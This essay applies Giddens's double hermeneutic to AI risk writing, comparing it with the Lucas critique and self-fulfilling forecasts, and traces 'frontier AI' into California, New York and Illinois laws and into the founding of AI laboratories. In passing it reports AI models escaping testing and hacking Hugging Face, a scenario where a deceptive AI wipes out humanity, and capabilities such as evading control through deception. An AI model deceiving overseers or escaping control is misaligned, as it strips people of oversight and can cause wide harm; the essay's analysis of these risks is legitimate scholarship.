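# Giddens's double hermeneutic and the effects of AI risk writing on what it describes

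## What Giddens meant by the double hermeneutic

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens used the term "double hermeneutic" to mean that social scientists interpret a world its members have already interpreted, and that those members take up the scientists' concepts in turn. For example, social scientists use class to sort people by economic position, and people also use it to describe themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as working class may choose a party or a union partly for that reason, and a sociologist who then studies her choices will find a sociological concept among her reasons. AI risk writing (research, forecasts, scenarios, journalism and fiction about harm from advanced AI) may fit the same analysis, because its readers include the policymakers and laboratory staff whose conduct it describes. Developers also train AI models on text that includes this writing, so the models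 themselves may pick up something from descriptions of AI.

### From lay concepts to sociology and back

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, began with the reading of difficult texts. In the nineteenth century, German scholars extended it to human conduct, which they thought an observer could understand only by reliving the experience of the people observed. In *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976), Giddens agreed that understanding conduct requires interpretation, but not that it requires reliving. He argued that understanding others is something everyone does constantly, rather than a special technique of scholars, and that social life would be impossible without it.

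Suppose a farm labourer touches his cap as the landowner rides past. The movement is a greeting and a mark of respect only because both men have the concepts of greeting and rank. The thesis starts from the idea that people act on concepts, and that these concepts are part of what the act is.

An observer who lacks the concepts therefore cannot even describe the act. Giddens calls what the observer needs mutual knowledge, the shared know-how that people use to make sense of one another. Dickie-Clark (1984), in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, describes it as what any competent person could be expected to know, and adds that most of it is tacit, meaning that people use it fluently but could not write it all down. Giddens distinguishes it from common sense, by which he means factual beliefs. If the labourer believes that landowners are born cleverer than other men, research can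 show that he is wrong. Research cannot in the same way correct his knowledge that touching the cap is a greeting, because the researcher relies on that knowledge to say what he did.

Now the sociologist writes the scene up as an instance of class deference. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens calls a term like this a second-order concept, because it presupposes that the people it describes have concepts of their own, the first-order ones. Karin Knorr-Cetina, in *Social and Scientific Method* (1981), traces the two levels to the philosopher Alfred Schutz. Giddens was interested in how second-order concepts can become first-order ones. The labourer reads a pamphlet about class, and the next time the landowner passes he keeps his hands in his pockets. He is now refusing to defer, which he could hardly have done before he had the idea of deference. Giddens holds that people can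 learn about any mechanism an analyst finds at work in their society and build it into what they do.

A concept's meaning may change as it passes from sociologists to the people they study. In rule D1, one of the rules that close *New Rules*, Giddens describes a continual "slippage" in which people appropriate the concepts that sociologists coined to analyse them, until the concepts become part of the conduct itself and their technical use may suffer. For example, a sociologist may define class by position in the labour market, while a labourer uses the word to mean roughly "them and us". A survey that asks the labourer about his class then no longer measures what the sociologist defined.

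Rule D1 uses "double" for two different things, and much of the later dispute comes from confusing them. The first is that sociology has two layers of interpretation. Anyone who learns a theory, in physics or sociology, has to master its vocabulary as a practice, which already takes interpretation. The sociologist also has to interpret the people under study, who had interpreted their world before any sociologist arrived. The second is the movement between these layers, in both directions. Giddens denies that physics has the second layer or the movement between the two.

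In a new introduction to *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1993), Giddens observed that original ideas in social science tend to disappear as people absorb them into ordinary practice, and that the most interesting ideas are the most likely to disappear this way. Successful concepts end up looking like things everybody always knew, which explains some of sociology's low standing.

### A logical claim and an empirical one

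The 1993 introduction also separates two claims that the 1976 text had mixed together. The logical claim is that nobody can seal off the concepts of social science from the people they describe. Those people already act on concepts, so they could also act on a new concept about themselves. This claim concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that anyone will take up a given concept, or that much will change if they do.

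Giddens's empirical claim is that modern societies do this constantly. All human action is reflexive in the sense that people in every period have monitored what they are doing. Institutional reflexivity is the narrower, modern habit organisations have of studying their own conditions and changing their practice in response. For example, a ministry might commission a survey of school admissions and then rewrite the admissions rules. Giddens thought that the decline of tradition encourages this habit and that the habit speeds the decline. He also thought that the social sciences are deeply involved in institutional reflexivity but are only part of it.

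Giddens refused to call this process a feedback loop. He wrote that it was "of the first importance" to see that feedback mechanisms are not the issue, and that concepts re-entering the world they describe produce "an essential erraticism". He did not explain the contrast, but he probably had in mind something like the difference between a boiler's response to a thermostat and people's response to a concept. The thermostat's signal is always a temperature, and the boiler always responds in one of two ways. When a concept returns to the people it describes, they have to interpret it, and they can do so in ways its author never considered. One labourer no longer touches his cap, another touches it ironically, and a third, who had never thought about deference, starts defending it as a fine old custom. The observer then cannot simply measure how much deference has changed, because touching a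 cap no longer means what it did.

For the same reason, Giddens thought it futile to treat self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts as contamination that a careful researcher could screen out. He granted that researchers can sometimes allow for such effects, but held that they give up control over their results when they publish them.

"Essential" is a strong word, though. Because people can take a concept in many ways, nothing guarantees a regular response, but it doesn't follow that responses are irregular. Some are surely quite regular. If a government publishes the income threshold for a grant, one can guess that some people earning just above it will report less. Giddens offers no measure of erraticism and doesn't say when to expect more or less of it.

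### The Dutch Project on Talents

Hans Harbers and Gerard de Vries (1993), in *Empirical consequences of the 'double hermeneutic'*, drew two hypotheses from the thesis to see whether it could be tested. The first is that when the common-sense interpretations behind some part of social life change, social scientists' interpretations should change with them. The second is that social scientists with a new concept should have to defend it to lay people as well as colleagues, as part of their scientific work and not merely as a civic duty. Harbers and de Vries used a study of Dutch schools as their case.

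The Project on Talents ran from 1961 to 1968 under the Leiden sociologist Frederik van Heek. According to Wesselingh (1996), in *The Dutch Sociology of Education*, its main question was which social factors kept gifted lower-class children out of the higher levels of the school system. In Giddens's account, the investigators expected to find many able children from poorer families in the wrong secondary schools. Instead, they found that children mostly went to schools that matched their measured abilities, and that those from poorer homes had already fallen behind in primary school. Van Kemenade's study of the project's values and political consequences, *Het Talentenproject, een case-study van de beperkte waardevrijheid van sociaal onderzoek*, also reports that few working-class pupils were lost in the move from primary to secondary school and that family finances had little influence on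 that move.

Most educational authorities accepted the conclusion, and the government based policy on it. Then another researcher, whom Giddens does not name, published a book with new calculations from the same data. Using a different concept of talent, he found the hidden reserve after all.

An article from the same dispute shows how much could depend on the concept. In *Verborgen talenten?*, van Kemenade and Kropman (1972) objected that the project had sorted pupils by a standardised test designed to predict success at school, parts of which they thought reflected a child's surroundings. They left those parts out and recalculated. Fewer than half of the unskilled workers' sons who were suited to further schooling by the revised scores went on to it. Among children from high-status families, the number who went on was 134 per cent of what the scores predicted for boys and 157 per cent for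 girls. In *Nogmaals: verborgen talenten?*, van Heek, Vervoort and van Weeren (1973) defended the original method. Both sides agreed that lower-class children had a poorer chance of completing this kind of schooling, but they disagreed about what it meant for a child to be suited to it.

The 1973 reply also deals with a smaller objection, a critic's suggestion that the schools had reacted to being studied. Van Heek's group answered that this could not have happened, because the headmasters did not know the project's real purpose. Concealment may well prevent such reactions while a study is under way, but it does not affect how ministers, teachers and parents interpret the published results, and the effect Giddens describes begins with that interpretation.

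Harbers and de Vries argue that the reanalysis helped break up a consensus. The original project had the same meritocratic idea of fairness as most of the public, that a school system is fair if it places children by ability. While that idea went unchallenged, sociologists could pass for independent experts, much as natural scientists do. Once it came under attack, they had to argue in several forums at once. The sociology of education split into rival camps, and their definitions of the problem passed back into the public debate.

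It is harder to say how far the sociologists' concepts caused any of this. Wesselingh credits the project with an enormous influence on government policy, from the first measures against the educational disadvantages of lower-class children to the later provision for priority areas. But van Daalen and de Regt (2004), in *Verborgen krenkingen in het onderwijs*, date the official pursuit of equal chances to the years after the Second World War. The law that reorganised secondary schooling passed in 1963, five years before the project's final report. They also describe a wider turn in the 1970s towards theories, several of them French, that schools reproduce inequality instead of reducing it. Some followers of those theories stopped speaking of working-class children's "arrears" and spoke of "differences", because the older word took middle-class standards for granted. So the Dutch reanalysis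 was one of several influences. The case is good evidence that concepts circulated between research and politics, with politics supplying the meritocratic idea in the first place, but weaker evidence that any one of them changed what happened in schools.

Giddens welcomed the study as a portrait of institutional reflexivity and rejected the rest of it. He replied that changes in common sense need not match changes in social science, since the two can be connected or opposed in many ways. He agreed that sociologists have to defend their findings before the people they write about, but for ethical and political reasons, because sociologists claim to know better than those people why things happen. He also saw no need for new research to prove that the double hermeneutic exists, since modern life offers so many examples. This is a reasonable defence of the general thesis, but it doesn't help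 with a particular concept, where someone still has to show who took the concept up and what they then did differently.

### Whether natural science has one too

Giddens held that the double hermeneutic belongs to social science alone. In *Language and the double hermeneutic in natural science*, Martin Eger (1999) suggested that philosophers kept seeking a boundary of this kind because, if interpretation is essential to the human sciences and foreign to the natural ones, scholars of human affairs need not pose as neutral investigators. Identifying this motive does not refute Giddens's claim, but Knorr-Cetina and William Lynch argued against it.

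Knorr-Cetina had spent a year watching scientists at a large research institute in Berkeley, most of them studying plant proteins. She found interpretation throughout their work. A technician recorded a "murky, possibly imaginary interface" between two layers of liquid in the laboratory log. A researcher explained that most people would have drawn a straight line through his data, and that he had seen a peak because he was always looking for an anomaly. These examples are evidence against the view that natural scientists just read off facts, but not against Giddens, whose rule D1 already allows that every science has to interpret.

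Her other argument challenges what she calls the feedback thesis, the idea that concepts return to the people they describe. (Giddens rejected the word "feedback" twelve years later.) She thinks the thesis rests on two assumptions: that only human beings have causal agency, and that knowledge changes their conduct through conscious reflection. She disputes the first by citing the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who holds that natural things have powers of their own and that the laws of nature limit what they can do without determining each event. She makes three points against the second. First, people may react to knowledge about themselves without reflecting on it. Second, people who do reflect often change nothing, because they must dislike what they have learned and also be able to bear the consequences of acting differently. Third, even if consciousness is peculiar to human beings, instinct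 is likewise peculiar to animals and force to physical bodies. Each science has its special subject, and she sees no reason why this one difference should split the sciences in two.

Lynch (1993), in *What does the double hermeneutic explain/justify?*, reached a similar view by a different argument. In Giddens's summary, Lynch points out that much of social life consists of some people speaking for others who stay silent, and that scientists speak for nature in the same way. Nature also changes as a result of the accounts people give of it. The laws of physics hold exactly only in closed conditions that never fully occur, so experimenters have to build those conditions, and engineers have to rebuild them outside the laboratory. Lynch's worry was also political. He thought that if natural scientists seem more independent of the public than sociologists do, it is because much work has gone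 into making them less accountable, and that reserving the double hermeneutic for social science helps to hide that work.

Giddens replied that natural scientists share mutual knowledge with one another and with the public, but not with the things they study. He added that nobody proposes that nature constructs accounts of itself, however radical their view of how scientists construct facts.

This rules out Lynch's comparison between silent people and silent nature. A sociologist who speaks for silent labourers can misrepresent their own understanding of what they are doing, whereas a chemist who speaks for a protein can't, because a protein has no such understanding. The appeal to natural powers also fails, since a thing can have powers without having concepts. So does the example of the engineers, who do use theories to alter nature, but are the only ones who hold those theories. Giddens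 answered the political worry separately. He had never said that natural science is independent of lay belief, and nothing in the thesis implies that the public should not interfere with it.

The reply is about nature, so it does not answer two of Knorr-Cetina's points about consciousness, which are about people. If people often react to published knowledge without reflecting on it, and often reflect on it without acting, then knowing that a concept has reached its subjects tells us little about how it will affect them. Giddens could accept both points, since he takes much of mutual knowledge to be tacit, but he would then need to explain when the uptake of a concept matters, and he does not. Her question about why this difference should divide the sciences has a partial answer, which is that the need for mutual knowledge affects whether a researcher can describe the subject matter at all,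 while instinct and force do not. Whether that is enough to make two kinds of science seems partly a dispute about labels.

The division between natural and social science is less clear than their names suggest. Giddens wrote that natural science does not deal with knowledgeable agents in the way social science does, "even in the case of most animal behaviour", and the word "most" allows for exceptions. He was sorting the things studied by whether they act on an understanding of what they are doing. In 1993 he had no reason to ask where this would put a language model, which has learned from text that people wrote about AI and produces an account of itself when asked.

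## The Lucas critique and self-fulfilling forecasts compared with Giddens's thesis

In 1976, the year Giddens published *New Rules*, the American economist Robert Lucas made a similar complaint about economics, now called the Lucas critique. Governments were using econometric models, sets of equations fitted to past statistics, to compare untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas argued that the models could not support such comparisons because the equations described how people had behaved under the old policies, and people would behave differently once they expected new ones.

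### Lucas's argument

In the models Lucas criticized, the state of the economy next year depends on its state this year, on policy, on random shocks and on fixed numbers called parameters, which economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist puts each into the equations and keeps the parameters the same.

Lucas's first premise is that the equations summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and firms invest, and that people make these decisions as well as they can in their circumstances. His second is that the best decision depends on what people expect. For example, a firm thinking of buying a machine this year has to consider next year's taxes. A new policy changes what people have reason to expect, so the parameters will change with it, and an economist who holds them fixed is in effect assuming that nobody notices the policy.

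One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had read it as a menu from which a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

and that people have expected 2% inflation for years. An economist who looks only at unemployment and inflation will find that the line "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" fits the data well. This line predicts 3% unemployment if the government raises inflation to 6%, and at first the prediction is right. Once people expect 6%, however, the bracket is zero and unemployment returns to 5%, now with higher inflation. To get back to 3%, the government would have to surprise people again with inflation of 10%.

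Lucas also explained why surprises should matter. In his model, each seller sees the price of his own goods but not the general price level. When his price rises, he can't tell whether demand for his goods has grown or all prices are rising, so he assumes some of both and produces somewhat more. If general inflation has been erratic, he attributes more of any rise in his price to inflation and responds less. A policy that makes inflation more erratic would therefore change what people expect and also shrink the 0.5 in the example.

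The critique mostly does not apply to short-term forecasting. Lucas thought forecasters did this well, partly because they kept re-estimating their equations and ignored data from before 1947. He took these habits as a sign that the parameters were drifting. He also thought economists could predict the effects of a new policy if it followed a stable rule that the public understood. Policymakers who wanted to forecast how citizens would respond had to "take the latter into their confidence".

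### How large the shift is

The main objection to the critique is that the shift may be small in practice. Lucas offered one estimate of its size. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms expected it to be permanent. A temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as Hall and Jorgenson's method would give. But in his model firms know the odds of the credit changing and adjust fully within a year, and he conceded that more realistic delays would probably reduce the figure.

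Studies of actual policy changes have found smaller effects. The dispute was under way by 1982, when McCallum's *Macroeconomics After a Decade of Rational Expectations* examined an attempt to play down the critique using vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from the past values of all of them. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Glenn Rudebusch investigated why statistical tests often found no break in such equations, even though the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seemed to have changed how it set interest rates. He showed that in plausible models with forward-looking households and firms, policy changes of that size would have altered the equations only slightly.

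In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which policy changes did shift the equations, and found that a standard test often missed the shift in samples of realistic length. Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Rudebusch's argument is stronger because it estimates how large the shift should have been, though only for policy changes like those the Federal Reserve had already made.

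Expectations can also move slowly. US unemployment rose above 10% when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s, even though it had announced that it would. In the worked example, cutting inflation from 6% to 2% raises unemployment to 7% if people still expect 6%, but leaves it at 5% if they believe the announcement at once. A model with fixed parameters may therefore be useful for a while, which is consistent with Lucas, who expected most adjustments to be slow.

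Not every broken relationship supports the critique, either. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki discusses the British "money demand function", which linked the stock of money to incomes and interest rates until reforms to bank lending in 1971. The economist Charles Goodhart mentioned a "law" in passing, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. But Patomäki points out that the reforms had freed banks to compete for customers, so they had reason to change their behaviour whether or not anyone was trying to control the money supply.

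### Forecasts that change the event

People can also react to a forecast. The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that make it false, as when a warning of a water shortage persuades them to save enough water to prevent one.

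Whether a forecast fulfils itself also depends on how precise it is. Patomäki, using a scheme by Richard Henshel, considers a central bank that forecasts higher inflation. Workers may then ask for higher wages and firms may raise their prices. If the bank forecast only that inflation would rise, these reactions make the forecast more likely to be right. But if it forecast 4%, they may push inflation to 6% and make the forecast wrong.

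A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for their reaction. A published forecast can still be correct if it is a fixed point of people's response, meaning that publishing it leads people to bring about exactly what it states. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

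Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of some harm leads people to take precautions, so that the true probability becomes 0.40 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 40% yields 20%, and publishing 20% yields 30%. A correct forecast has to satisfy

*p* = 0.40 − 0.5*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.40/1.5, or about 26.7%. No other figure comes true. A forecaster who did not know the formula could approach it by trial, publishing 40%, then 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, provided that people kept responding in the same way.

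A fixed point must exist if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, without jumping when the forecast changes slightly, and if both lie in the same closed range, as probabilities do between 0 and 1. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, the curve starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

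A jump can remove the fixed point. Suppose regulators do nothing while the published probability is below 30%, but at 30% or above they impose controls that cut the true probability from 40% to 10%. Any forecast below 30% then leaves the true probability at 40%, and any other forecast lowers it to 10%, so every forecast is wrong. Legal thresholds, including those in some laws on AI developers, might create jumps like this.

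There can also be more than one fixed point. In Merton's example, a trusted forecast that the bank will survive would come true, and so would a trusted forecast that it will fail, so a forecaster whom everyone believes in effect chooses between them. An accurate forecast is also not always the most useful one. In the harm example, publishing a forecast of 80% would reduce the true probability to zero, while publishing the correct forecast would leave it at 26.7%. Patomäki argues that the main aim of social science is to bring about desirable outcomes rather than to predict accurately. Taken literally, this argument would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, at least for as long as people believed them.

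### Whether Giddens adds anything

The Lucas critique, the argument about self-fulfilling forecasts and Giddens's double hermeneutic concern people who respond to what others say or do about them, but they differ in what changes and how.

| | What changes | Whether people must read the theory | Whether anyone can model the response in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas critique | Expectations, and the decisions that depend on them | No; they only need to notice the policy | Yes, if the policy follows a rule that people understand |
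| Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts | The event | No, but they must hear the forecast or rumour | Yes, if the forecaster knows how people respond to each possible forecast |
| Double hermeneutic | The concepts people act with | They must take up its concepts, perhaps at second hand | Sometimes, but nothing guarantees a regular response |

Economists soon began to model the responses Lucas described. For example, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* sets out a way to simulate existing models while letting people's expectations change with the policy, and applies it to different rates of money growth.

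In *New Rules*, Giddens treated self-fulfilling forecasts as one part of a much larger phenomenon. He held that generalisations about society depend on unintended consequences that people keep reproducing, and that a generalisation changes once people learn of it and act on it. The Phillips curve fits this account well. In Lucas's model, nobody intends the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. It exists because sellers misread prices, and it disappears when they stop misreading them. This can happen without sellers having heard of the Phillips curve, though a union that read about the curve and demanded wages tied to prices would also be an example of what Giddens described.

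Giddens discussed macroeconomics in a 1986 lecture, *Social Theory and Problems of Macroeconomics*, and in an essay with the same title a year later. According to Jackson's *Culture, Society and Economic Theory* (1993), Giddens credits new classical macroeconomics, the school associated with Lucas, in the essay with seeing that people have a model of the world they live in. This school assumes rational expectations, meaning that people use the information they have well and make no systematic errors. Jackson thinks this assumption wastes the insight because it gives everyone the right model, namely the economist's own.

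This criticism is fair but easy to overstate. Patomäki writes that Lucas and his followers assume perfect foresight, but Lucas's sellers make mistakes all the time, and Lucas denied that people could instantly work out a new policy. Jackson's point still holds, because the sellers are wrong only about how much prices have risen and never disagree with the economist about what kind of economy they live in.

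An economist could still reply that Giddens only describes changes in expectations in vaguer terms. When the labourer reads his pamphlet about class, perhaps he learns that other labourers resent the landowner too, and so expects more support if he keeps his hands in his pockets. A model could include that change in what he expects. Lucas and Simon also set out when a response will be predictable, and Lucas tried to estimate its size, while Giddens did neither.

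However, a model like this has to start with a list of the things people can do and expect, and a new concept can change the list. A labourer who forgets to touch his cap and one who refuses to touch it look the same from outside, but the landowner may ignore the first and fire the second. A modeller who recorded only whether each man touched his cap would miss the difference. She could add refusal to the list, but only if she knew that the labourers had begun to think of leaving their caps untouched as a refusal.

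The fixed-point result has a similar limit, because the equation for *p* makes sense only if the harm means the same thing before and after publication. In the Dutch dispute over schooling, someone might have forecast how many talented working-class children would miss further education. Once the researchers disagreed about what talent was, no single outcome could have shown whether the forecast was right.

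So Giddens adds something, though less than he implies with his remark about "essential erraticism". The economists' account is better when people keep the same concepts and revise only their expectations, because it makes predictions that can fail. But when the concepts change, an economist needs to know how people now understand what they are doing, and Giddens explains why the old data may not reveal it.

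### Looping effects and performativity

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which classifying people changes them, so that the classification has to change too. One of his examples was multiple personality, where patients and therapists changed their behaviour in response to the diagnosis and experts then revised their descriptions of it. His subject is narrower than Giddens's, since it covers kinds of person rather than social concepts in general. He also recognised that the loop can work through institutions. A diagnosis can change how a school treats a child, and so change the child, even if the child never understands the diagnosis.

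The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied performativity, the idea that economics helps make the economy it describes. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he examined a formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Market prices at first differed noticeably from the formula's, moved closer as traders adopted it, and diverged again after the crash of 1987. Traders could use printed sheets of the formula's prices without understanding the theory, so the theory could affect the market without changing how they thought about it. MacKenzie also asked whether using a theory makes it more or less accurate, whereas Giddens's thesis requires only that people take up a theory's concepts.

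The Lucas critique may have changed economic policy. Moos (2016), in *The Transvaluation of the Theory of Economic Policy*, considers the hypothesis that it weakened economists' and policymakers' belief that they could usefully intervene in the economy. Patomäki credits Lucas's preference for fixed rules over discretion with a major effect on policy around the world, and calls it a good example of performativity. Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of rules that people understood, so the pessimism Moos describes goes further than he did. If policymakers concluded that intervention was hopeless, they changed his idea as they adopted it, much as Giddens would expect. But the inflation of the 1970s had also given them reasons to distrust the old models, and it is hard to separate the paper's influence from that of the events.

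## How AI risk writing changes policy and laboratories

Giddens's thesis, applied to AI risk writing, has four steps. Researchers coin a concept, officials or firms adopt it, they act differently because of it, and the original description then fits them better or worse than before. Adoption is the easiest step to check, because officials and firms leave a record of the words they use. Showing that a concept changed what they did is harder, because it requires some idea of what they would have done without it.

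### "Frontier AI" in three state laws

People spoke loosely of models "at the frontier" before *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined the term. The paper defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, in turn, was one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

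Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped to write the paper, so the concept described some of the people who wrote about it. This differs from the story of the labourer and the pamphlet, in which the sociologist and the labourer are different people.

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses danger only in a separate term, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done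 one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had merged a definition of "dangerous capabilities" into this one.

The paper and the law therefore classify some models differently. Suppose a small company uses modest computing power to train a general model that can help a novice make a virus. It would be a frontier model under the 2023 definition but not under the law. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

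The law kept the test of dangerous capability elsewhere. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature uses computing power and revenue to decide whom the law covers, but leaves the companies to decide what counts as dangerous.

This looks like the slippage Giddens described, but the researchers had more or less invited it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply. In an appendix, they mentioned 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure three months later. Its drafters may have taken the figure from the paper or from the discussions behind it. President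 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Illinois threshold mirrors its figure, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

New York and Illinois mostly copied California. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer almost word for word. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does the same. The duties differ, however. For example, California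 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, while only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. Because the definitions were copied, the three texts are not independent evidence of the concept's influence. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard.

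The evidence for adoption is therefore very good, at least for the term and the number. The evidence that the concept changed what developers do is weaker. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The same research may have influenced those frameworks, but the law then mainly made an existing practice compulsory. Events have also mattered. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a stronger one after its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack seems to explain that reversal better than anything researchers had written.

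### Whether developers adjust to the threshold

Lucas's argument implies that developers will respond to a threshold once they know about it. They might stop a training run just below 10²⁶ operations, or look for less compute-intensive ways to improve a model. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned that thresholds could tempt developers to game them. Cohere is itself a developer, and someone from its research lab had co-written the 2023 paper.

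No clear case of a developer doing this seems to have come to light. That is weak evidence that nobody has, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, regulators have no independent technical means of checking the computing power that developers report. The temptation may also be small, since a company that can afford such a training run probably gains more from a better model than from avoiding some paperwork. A threshold above which developers needed a licence would be a harder test of Lucas's argument.

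The link between computing power and capability has weakened for another reason. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to work on each answer. The extra training took little computing power, but scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do this under any law, and it released o1 about a year before California enacted SB 53. Like the British banks after 1971, OpenAI changed its behaviour for reasons unrelated to anyone's use of the old relationship.

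The threshold will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. "Frontier" would be an odd name for a group of 200 models. California's legislature anticipated this problem and told a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

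The legal description of frontier AI is likely to fit less well over time. This is a problem for the law but not a double hermeneutic, because so far the cause seems to be technical progress rather than developers' knowledge of the description. Researchers can also keep using the term in their own way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for computing power.

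### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

The evidence is better that risk writing affected the founding of two of the leading laboratories, because the founders gave their reasons. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI much more capable than people might pursue goals harmful to them and be impossible to stop. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised it on his blog, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI that December.

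Court records from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI include an email that Altman sent him in May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided that almost certainly no one could. If so, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is better evidence than a founder's later recollections because there was no company yet to promote, though Altman was writing to a rich potential backer whose fears he knew.

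In 2023 Altman also tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so these remarks are weaker evidence.

The court records also include a 2017 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, another founder. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He objected that the control Musk wanted over the company could produce one. The founders had adopted an idea about the dangers of AI and were now using it to argue about who should run the company.

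At Anthropic, the writers of AI risk work are hard to separate from its readers. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a well-known paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. Altman had reasoned in much the same way in his email.

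In both cases, people read or wrote warnings about advanced AI and responded by building it. Bostrom had worried that competing projects would cut corners on safety, and each new laboratory adds a competitor, so his description may be more accurate now than when he wrote it. But Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, before either company existed, and other people would surely have trained large models anyway. Risk writing probably affected who led the field and perhaps how soon large models were trained, but we can't tell by how much from the founders' emails.

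### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. A government that believes its rivals are racing may neglect safety and see cooperation as a way of losing. The description would then help to start the race it described, as the rumour about Merton's bank caused the bank to fail.

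These researchers did not coin the idea of an AI race. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to stop describing AI development as a race, but they had little visible success. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, provides a more detailed example of how one official read AI risk writing. In the scenario, a leading American company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the Americans press on and AI eventually wipes out humanity, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

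The next month Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The interview shows that the scenario reached a very senior official, but not that it changed his mind. At a summit in Paris that February, Vance had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His doubt about pausing is close to the reasoning that leads to disaster in the scenario's first ending. The scenario may have given him a reason to race, although it warns against racing, or he may have kept the view he already had.

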